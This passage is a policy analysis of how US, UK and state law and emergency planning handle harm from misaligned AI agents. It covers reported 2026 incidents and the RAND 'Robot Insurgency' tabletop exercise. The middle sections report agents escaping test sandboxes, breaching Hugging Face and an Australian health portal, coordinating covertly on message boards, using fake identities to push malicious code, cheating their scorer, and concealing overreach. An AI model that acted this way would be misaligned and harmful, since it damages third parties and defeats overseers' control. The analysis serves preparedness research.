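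The first two powers come from the Stafford Act, the main US law on disaster relief. A loss of water would probably not count as a major disaster, partly because Congress chose to narrow the definition. In 1974 Congress had defined both major disasters and emergencies to include any "other catastrophe". President Carter then declared emergencies for chemical waste at Love Canal in 1978 and for the arrival of Cuban refugees in 1980, which caused controversy, according to the Congressional Research Service, over whether the law should cover catastrophes that were not natural. In 1988 Congress limited major disasters to natural catastrophes and to fires, floods and explosions "regardless of cause", and widened emergencies to any occasion on which the President finds that federal help is needed.

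The rule therefore depends more on the physical form of the damage than on anyone's intent. If the agent's pumping schedule had burst a reservoir and flooded the streets, the event could have qualified as a major disaster. If a human terrorist had shut down the same pumps, the event would be just as hard to qualify as the agent's shutdown. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2017) found it unclear whether an attack would qualify if it involved something other than a fire or explosion. The Act covers the case of the factory's agent poorly, but not because the agent falls between hazards and threats.

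The type of declaration limited federal aid to Flint, Michigan, in 2016. That January, with the city's water supply contaminated, the governor asked for both an emergency and a major disaster declaration. The federal government approved the emergency but refused the major disaster because the contamination was not a natural event, a fire, a flood or an explosion. The governor appealed and lost within two days. The State of Michigan's *President Obama grants Gov. Rick Snyder's request for emergency declaration in Flint* (2016) describes the approved aid as up to 90 days of water, filters and test kits, limited to $5 million unless Congress approved more, with the state required to match 25 percent. For the 200,000 people in the factory example, $5 million would be $25 each.

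The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 was man-made and received a major disaster declaration, so it is a little too simple to explain the Flint decision by calling that crisis man-made, as commentators often do, for example in *When a Disaster is Not a “Disaster” and Why That Title Matters* (2016). The President also has discretion, and President Clinton refused New York's request for a major disaster declaration after the TWA Flight 800 explosion. A major disaster declaration requires a request from a governor or tribal chief executive, whereas the President can sometimes declare an emergency without one (FEMA, *Stafford Act*).

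FEMA can help without a disaster declaration. The President or the Secretary of Homeland Security can ask it to coordinate the federal response to any incident, and it took on eleven such deployments in 2022 and 2023. This would bring experienced coordinators to the town, but not the grants that come with a declaration.

The Secretary of Homeland Security has a separate power for cyber incidents. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary can declare a significant incident if the harm is serious enough and other resources are likely to fall short. A single town's outage might be too small to need a declaration. After making one, the Secretary must tell Congress who the perpetrator was, but only "if known". A declaration lasts up to 120 days, is renewable, and opens a fund for which Congress authorised $20 million a year. The power expires in November 2028. It is meant to provide voluntary assistance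 to organisations outside the federal government, so the Secretary could send engineers to the utility but could not use the declaration to order the factory to switch off its agent.

The EPA's power to give orders depends on the cause of the danger. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the agency can step in when local authorities have not acted and people's health is in imminent danger from a contaminant, a terrorist attack or another intentional act "designed to disrupt" the supply of safe drinking water. The factory's agent did not set out to cause the outage, so this wording fits poorly and the EPA might have to rely on contamination instead. That could be realistic, since dirty water can seep into pipes that have lost pressure, but it would be odd for federal powers to depend on whether the outage also contaminated the water.

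In the United States, the legal powers that apply regardless of cause mostly provide money and help, while the powers to compel someone to act tend to require a culprit or a particular kind of damage. This works well enough for most disasters, because an order can't stop something like a hurricane. It works less well for a misaligned AI agent, because someone could usually switch it off.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 comes closer to covering both needs. Its main definition of an emergency is "an event or situation which threatens serious damage to human welfare", and its examples include disruption of the water supply. The Act mentions cause only in a separate clause about war and terrorism that threaten national security. Whether or not the agent behind an emergency acted with intent, local councils, the police and the health service must assess the risk and plan for it, and water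 companies must cooperate.

The same Act lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations. These can allow officials to take or destroy property and can ban specified activities, which could include running a particular AI system. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may be too slow or too weak, and the regulations lapse after 30 days at most. Governments are reluctant to use this power. Ministers relied on other laws even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they would be unlikely to make emergency regulations for one town if a telephone call to the factory might solve the problem.

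### Laws that name loss of control

California has gone furthest in writing misaligned AI into law. The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced "frontier" models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, as well as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Legislators needed only that short phrase to cover acts with no human culprit, which suggests that other legislatures could close similar gaps without much difficulty.

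However, the developer might not have to report the water outage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists loss of control as a reportable incident only when it causes death or bodily injury, and a town can lose water for a day without anyone being hurt or killed. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

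A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would easily cover the agent. Its definition of loss of control, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote it, includes an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" or pursues goals different from those its designers or operators intended. The definition doesn't require an injury, but it also includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, even an AI assistant that formats a spreadsheet wrongly. A definition this broad may be acceptable for the bill's purpose, which is to have the Department of Energy evaluate risks, but it would be unworkable as a trigger for an emergency response.

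Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose sorting incidents by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is very damaging and hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The water outage would probably be a deviation. This scheme would help officials avoid raising the alarm too often, and they could use it without settling the question of intent. But responders may not know how hard an agent is to contain until they try.

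When SB 53 does apply, its reporting deadlines suit regulators better than responders. Any frontier developer must notify the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident, according to National Law Review. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says the deadline falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and that the aim is to let governments intervene before incidents escalate. Either deadline could achieve that for a danger that builds over weeks, but both are too long for a case like the factory's, where the agent came back within an hour.

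The reports may also fail to reach the people who need them. The law does not require the factory or the utility to report, although members of the public can do so through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, it must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary, which may help utilities plan but will come too late to help with any particular incident.

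New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) states that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The 72-hour deadline is a real improvement on 15 days, but faster reporting does not determine which agency should lead, give that agency the power to have a model switched off, or ensure that anyone has practised doing so.

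Researchers have asked the federal government to fill these gaps since at least 2024. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues recommended an AI emergency unit, a hotline staffed by specialists, clearer responsibilities for each agency, and plans with triggers agreed in advance and tested in drills. They noted that AI risks were missing from the National Preparedness Report. CNAS, a Washington think tank, found in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that the government's AI plans still left questions about authority open. It proposed putting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small technical body in the Commerce Department, in charge of AI risks across the government, and holding regular exercises with AI companies.

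The proposal makes sense for judging how dangerous a model is, but less so for running an emergency, because the Commerce Department lacks FEMA's experience of moving supplies and the FBI's investigative powers. A workable arrangement might be for the Center to advise the existing lead agencies, with one named official responsible for contacting the developer and the firm. This would fill the gap at the factory without creating another emergency service.

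*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025. The experts thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely to be adopted within five to ten years, and they grew more sceptical about most of the options over three rounds of questions. The AI incidents of 2026 have since given Congress more reason to act.

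By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major AI proposals, none of which was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. These powers would apply mainly to developers and their models. They could stop a developer from releasing the factory's agent to more customers, but a water utility would still need someone to call when its pumps trip.

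The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to covering the factory's case. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so the utility could seek compensation without proving that anyone meant to harm it. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could be useful contacts in an emergency. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until summer 2028.

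## What AI agents did without instruction in 2026, and how it was classified

In the summer of 2026, AI agents got into computer systems that nobody meant them to touch. Companies and officials had to classify each case as an attack, an accident, a crime or a faulty product, sometimes before they knew whose agent was responsible. The known harm was small. Several of the cases arose in hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, so they reveal little about how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They are better evidence of how institutions react when an agent breaks into a system without being told to.

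### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July because they inferred it might hold material about their test. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

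Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 took part in the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

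The investigation was only partly independent. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could redact anything that was not already public. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the totals are good estimates rather than exact counts.

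Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, using AI to sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from end to end. The company did not know which model was involved or who was behind the attack, and wrote of an "attacker" and an "adversary". It closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, changed its credentials, brought in forensic specialists and went to the police. It later estimated that the agents had been active in its systems for about two and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

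All those steps would have been right against a human hacker, and they worked here too. Hugging Face was wrong about the culprit, but the mistake did little to weaken its first response, because locking out an intruder doesn't require knowing why it broke in.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and advised other defenders to have one ready. This may be the most useful advice in the disclosure for a water utility with a small security team.

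OpenAI was slower to realise what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI to unusual activity by its own agents, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and connected the cases. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI knew about it.

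OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, stopping the tests on 20 July, telling the public the next day, and stopping all training and use of the research model by 25 July. This supports the idea that attribution is especially valuable when the agent is misaligned.

### The repair that did not hold

OpenAI had dealt with an earlier version of the problem. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents taking the same test but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal software service and knocked it offline. Responders found signs of a serious compromise, cut off the agents' access and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way onto the internet.

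This is the closest real parallel to the water utility example, where the agent undid the engineers' repair. OpenAI's staff made a competent repair that would probably have been enough for an ordinary software fault, but not for agents that kept looking for another route.

An internal OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. That could happen in any large organisation, whatever labels it uses, so it does not show that OpenAI failed because it chose the wrong category. But OpenAI also acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is separately reviewing how it handles "alignment incidents" in training and testing. The need for a separate review suggests that its security procedures do not fully cover these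 incidents.

### Anthropic's mistaken simulation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* (McKerchar) reported that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which its model Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. In each, Anthropic had asked Claude to find hidden information in what it described as a simulated network. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed.

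Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, it did have access. When Claude came across real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise. Capacity reported that Anthropic called the incidents an "operational failure", which seems right for most purposes. These cases fit the accident category best, because the model was doing roughly what its instructions described and the people who set up the test were wrong about its internet access.

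According to Sibenco, incidents involving Meta and a second incident involving OpenAI also happened at the same testing firm, Irregular. Several incidents at one contractor suggest a shared weakness in how the tests were set up. Accident investigators are good at finding that kind of cause, and looking for a hostile actor would have wasted time.

The two victims that noticed nothing never considered how to classify the incidents. A planner who counted only incidents reported by victims would have missed most of this small group. According to Cyber Daily, Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

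### The British government's own tests

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. The institute allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what a capable attacker could do. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

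On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and declared a security incident when they found the malicious code. They shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. Unlike OpenAI in June, the institute stopped the tests once it had traced an alert to its agents. It then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

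Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate overstates how often the behaviour arose independently, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

In the institute's tests, one run in 12 included unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic found about one incident per 47,000 runs. These figures come from different tests and measure different things, so neither is the "true" rate. The gap matters to anyone estimating likelihood from exposure, because the rate at which agents overstep can differ by a factor of thousands depending on the model, the task and how much freedom the agent has.

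### An Australian health portal

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June and reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines for internal work at OpenAI. The case is more worrying than its small harm suggests because the agent's assignment was ordinary research rather than hacking.

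The agent obtained public and non-public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. It did not reach anyone's medical records, and Albanese reported no "broader compromises" of the country's network. The main complaint was about delay, since officials learned of the breach almost three months after it happened (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have done more to notify the government promptly after discovering the breach.

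Albanese used the language of attack, telling reporters that the agent had "infiltrated" the site, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". The government set up a task force to investigate, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reported, and began checking whether the agent had reached other systems. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reported that the Department of Home Affairs also issued a mandatory direction to government bodies after a "Medicare incident" (presumably this breach).

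Faster notification would have helped the officials more than a better definition. They could investigate a breach equally well whether a hostile state or a faulty program caused it, but they had to know about it first. Three months is long enough for an organisation to delete the logs that would show what an intruder did.

### A gym class and a public wiki

In the smallest case, an Australian asked an AI assistant based on Claude to book a gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system, reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list but could not undo the removal. Nemko Digital's *Autonomous AI Agent Hacks Gym Website in Australia* (2026) called this a cyber attack in its headline. That term is technically defensible but out of proportion to the harm, since the other customer lost a place on a waiting list.

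It is still the best small-scale example of the factory case. A customer asked for something legitimate, the agent took it at a stranger's expense, and nobody involved meant the stranger any harm. The gym, like the water utility, had no contract with the agent's developer and no say in how the customer set up the agent.

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports another case, in which the agents used the site as a message board and the company kept quiet about it for weeks. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a security specialist who complained that roughly 18,000 messages built up on a public website, apparently the same one, before independent researchers worked out what was happening. Leaving messages on a public wiki need not break anything, so there was hardly an intrusion to classify, and a team watching for break-ins or outages could easily miss such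 activity.

### Attack, accident, crime or product fault

The table shows how those involved treated the five clearest cases. "None known" means that there is no known public record of police action, though the police may have acted.

| Case | Whoever ran the agent | Victim | Police | Other officials | Procedure that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Failure of alignment and security | Attack by an unknown party, later seen as lacking malice | Complaint made, outcome not public | Australia: a test that went too far. US states: possible breach of consumer law | Cyber response, then a state investigation |
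| Three organisations that Claude entered | Operational failure | Two did not notice | None known | European Commission received a briefing | Anthropic's review of past tests |
| UK tests | Security incident | Malicious code; for GitHub, a breach of its terms | None known | The tester was itself a government body | Shutdown, clean-up and a planned outside review |
| Australian health portal | New kind of cyber incident | Infiltration | None known | Prime minister demanded faster notification | Task force |
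| Gym booking | The user had not approved the action | Not known | None known | Cyber agency: goal misalignment | Public guidance |

The labels differ most in the Hugging Face case, which has the fullest record. The victim regarded it as an attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) called it an "accidental hack", which combines the two categories without explaining how they fit together. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the failure was one of alignment as much as of security. These descriptions are compatible because they cover different stages. The training and testing went wrong at OpenAI, and the result was an intrusion at Hugging Face.

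Hugging Face filed a police complaint before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were behind the breach. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Public statements on the case from the FBI, CISA or the Justice Department are hard to find, though investigators often don't comment on open cases.

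Delangue's remark does not settle whether anyone committed a crime, because liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on intentional access rather than malice. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) raised the question of whether a company could be liable under the Act when the intruder was an autonomous agent with no direct human instruction. OpenAI says nobody there wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face.

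By contrast, 15 American states argued in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI may have broken laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. They told it to preserve its records and to stop the tests until it could show it could run them responsibly. Alabama then opened an investigation. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) refers to an "intrusion" throughout, but its legal basis is a law against deceptive trade practices. It demands details of the safety measures, the damage, any similar incidents, and any employee who had raised concerns about model testing.

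Consumer law lets a state question the company behind the agent without first identifying a human hacker, although it is an odd fit for a computer intrusion, since Hugging Face was not a misled consumer. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, called the episode an "AI lab leak", and Alabama Daily News reports that his investigation concerns the company's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products". This amounts to treating the episode much more like an industrial accident, in which a dangerous product escaped, than like a burglary.

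The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which runs the country's cyber security agency, classified two cases differently. On 24 July, ASD (2026) described the Hugging Face intrusion as testing in which the models "took actions beyond their intended testing environment", and focused on what it showed about their abilities. On 11 August, ASD (2026) treated the gym booking as a case of goal misalignment and "specification gaming", in which an agent does what a request literally says in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

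The second label would have suited the first case at least as well. ASD wrote its July notice three days after OpenAI came forward and a month before the detailed reports, so the difference is probably due to timing. Both notices advised limiting what agents can reach, monitoring them and keeping a person in charge of important actions, so the advice hardly depended on the label. ASD had also described misalignment in its guidance before the gym case occurred, so at least one government security agency already had a category for an agent that nobody directed.

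The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in a public monitor and does not represent the organisation's official views. The monitor sorts events into incidents and hazards, and the entry classifies the breach as an incident because it directly harmed property. It does not address motive. Emergency planners could misread "hazard" here, because they contrast it with "threat", while the monitor contrasts it with "incident".

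METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also does not divide cases into hazards and threats. It collects 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each by how far the agent knowingly overstepped and how much it did to conceal this. In 25 cases, the agent both knowingly overstepped and tried to conceal it. The collection includes only bad behaviour, so this proportion does not show how common deception is among agents. But the two scores would help a responder, who needs to know how far an intruder may go and whether to trust its logs.

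Politicians responded in general terms. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to MeriTalk. SBS reported that President Trump was "looking at controls" and that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the European Commission. None of the cases cut off a town's water or power, so they tested cyber response and consumer law far more than emergency planning.

They also provide only limited support for the claim that a poor fit with the categories causes inaction, since Hugging Face and the UK institute both responded promptly without resolving what kind of danger they faced. The better evidence concerns disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a company statement, apparently from OpenAI, saying the company was still working on a framework for cases that "don't look like traditional security incidents". If OpenAI had rules for reporting break-ins but none for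 agents using someone else's wiki, the missing category may have contributed to its silence. But companies also have commercial reasons to withhold embarrassing news, and blaming a missing framework is convenient for them.

### Whether the agents had goals of their own

Most official accounts describe agents that pursued an assigned task too far. OpenAI's technical report calls the intrusion "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". The UK institute likewise concluded that its agent acted to complete its assigned challenge. The institute had asked the agents in its tests to solve a challenge, but not to deceive a volunteer who maintained a piece of public software, so Semafor overstated the case in arguing that they "were doing what was asked of them" because the tests concerned offensive hacking.

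The agents' behavior in the Hugging Face incident is harder to describe as simple diligence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent acknowledging in its written reasoning that attacking the company was "arguably unauthorized". Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and looked for information or access that might help the group. Wijk and colleagues found that some risked failing their own task by running experiments to learn something for the others. Nobody had assigned them to help a group, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

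The two investigations also disagree about motive. OpenAI says a main motive was to find solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Many of the agents had already obtained the hidden data by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the intrusion gained them nothing. A planner who predicted the agents' next target from what would actually help them would have been wrong.

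On either account, the agents were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they sought a passing score in ways their developer did not want. Whether Claude was misaligned in Anthropic's tests is less clear, because it had false information about where it was. In the UK tests, the institute could not be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, as it wrote in a passage of its technical report that Willison quotes. The Iowa attorney general's remark that the AI "weaponized itself" describes none of these cases well, because it suggests an ambition that nobody has demonstrated.

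For emergency planners, the practical difference between an overzealous agent and one with lasting aims of its own is that the overzealous agent should stop when its task ends. Much of the Hugging Face activity did wind down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Engineers could also have measured a cause of the risk beforehand. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Checking that tasks are possible and giving agents an acceptable way to give up are ordinary accident prevention measures.

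Ending one agent's task may not end the incident. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to an internal system. In the UK tests, later agents also picked up an earlier one's accounts. Whoever switches off the factory's agent would therefore also have to search the utility's network for anything it left there, as they would after a human intruder.

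## What officials did in simulated crises

In the AI incidents of 2026, no cabinet had to choose a response before it knew the cause. The closest evidence of how officials would choose comes from tabletop exercises, in which players talk through an invented crisis. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is the most directly relevant to misaligned AI.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same simulated crisis over two months from spring 2025, each with different players. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the US National Security Council's principals, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. RAND set the scenario only 12 to 18 months ahead because AI is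 improving quickly and RAND wanted to explore a crisis that could happen soon. Players were told to assume that technology and geopolitics had not changed much by then.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what the president should do, who the likely culprit is and how to prevent another attack.

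The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate. The players review their earlier advice and decide what to recommend now.

The crisis resembles the water utility case on a far larger scale, except that nobody can switch off the agents in RAND's story, while the factory's agent has an owner who can.

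### One attack, incompatible responses

The responses that players favoured depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected culprit | What players thought the attack called for | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating it as an act of war and moving to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
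| Rogue AI agents | Locking down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

Players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while also asking it for close help against a rogue AI agent. If the president had guessed wrong in the first week and mobilised against China, the United States would have had to seek help a week later from the country it had just threatened.

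The sharpest contrast was between two kinds of threat, so these results are not strong evidence that the division between hazards and threats matters in a crisis. China and terrorists are both human adversaries, yet players wanted to confront China when it was behind the attack and recruit its help when terrorists were. They approached China in much the same way whether the attacker was a terrorist group or a rogue AI. Players could not have chosen a response knowing only that the attack was a "threat", because they needed to know whether a foreign state was behind it.

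Players asked for a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional, which is close to asking whether it was a hazard or a threat. Smith and colleagues report that the answer would have informed the players' choice of response, but they don't explain how.

Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they mostly treated the agents as an enemy. They wanted ways to counterattack, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted rules of engagement and a better understanding of the agents' psychology. The official American definition of an adversary excludes software, but this does not seem to have affected how the players responded.

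The format may have encouraged officials to focus first on an enemy. RAND had used this kind of exercise, which it calls "The Day After", to study nuclear proliferation, and in 1995 it ran six sessions of one about a conflict between the United States and Iran, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. For Robot Insurgency, it invited current officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Emergency managers might have focused first on drinking water.

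### What players would do anyway, and what they lacked

Players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was responsible. They would strengthen cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But disconnecting a data centre could stop hospitals or banks from working, and players asked for estimates of the wider economic and social effects of their emergency measures.

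In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure to protect it from attack, but they doubted the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Officials would face legal limits on giving companies orders, and they would also need help from the firms that make and run the machines, many of them abroad. A remote off switch might fail if the agents already controlled the machine, so some players suggested building physical switches into the equipment.

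The players wanted several other things that the government would have to arrange beforehand:

- a team able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly and trace its origin or owner, probably with help from AI companies
- secure communications, in case the agents had compromised ordinary networks
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
- a private channel to the Chinese government for discussing rogue AI

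The players also wanted a plan, written before the crisis, for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, whoever had caused the attack. They thought the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for such a plan. Some of them had held senior government posts, so their opinion is useful evidence that a plan was missing in 2025, but not that the division between hazards and threats was the reason. Nothing in the report suggests that the players blamed that division.

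Writing the plan would mean settling disagreements. In the two runs that discussed public messaging, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

### How much the exercise can show

The first turn of RAND's scenario gave players an attack with no identified culprit and asked them how to respond to that uncertainty, so their call for better attribution is hardly surprising. Their judgement that different suspects required incompatible responses is more informative, because they could have decided that one cautious response would do for every suspect.

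It is also generous to describe the players as officials. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations.

| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Only the fourth run consisted entirely of people with government experience. Smith and colleagues combine the findings from all four, so readers cannot check whether the officials reacted differently from the analysts. Players in the same room also influence one another, so the exercise is closer to four independent observations than to 50.

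The notes are another weakness. Notetakers recorded both what players asked for and what the discussion implied they needed, and RAND analysts then judged which issues had mattered most. This is a sensible way to collect ideas, but some of the "needs" may be the organisers' own inferences. The report gives no count of how many players supported each measure.

RAND had no comparison group, which is the most serious limitation for the question of hazards and threats. Every group faced an unknown attacker first and a rogue AI second. To find out whether an unclear category slows people down, RAND would have to give other groups a scenario with the same deaths and damage but a different cause, such as a known criminal gang or a faulty software update, and compare how long they took to act. Researchers build games for this kind of measurement. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes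 Tantalus, which was designed to produce large datasets on whether deterrence works in cyberspace.

Girven, a RAND researcher, describes the goal of these exercises as preparedness rather than prediction. Robot Insurgency did well by that standard. It produced a concrete list of missing tools and showed that people with relevant knowledge wanted to identify the culprit before choosing a foreign policy. It cannot show how a real cabinet would behave, or that the division between hazards and threats causes governments to neglect AI.

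RAND may let future players attribute the attack quickly, which would test whether attribution helps as much as the first groups expected. It has plenty of opportunities, since RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that it has run hundreds of simulations.

### The same confusion with human culprits

Three exercises provide a rough comparison. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, an AI model whose developer the government has funded, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download.

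The culprits were clearly human, so the officials could easily tell whether they faced a hazard or a threat. But they still spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, because nobody had agreed beforehand when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. The comparison with RAND's American exercise is loose because the players and the story differed, but it suggests that missing thresholds and poor information can delay a government's response even when the category is clear.

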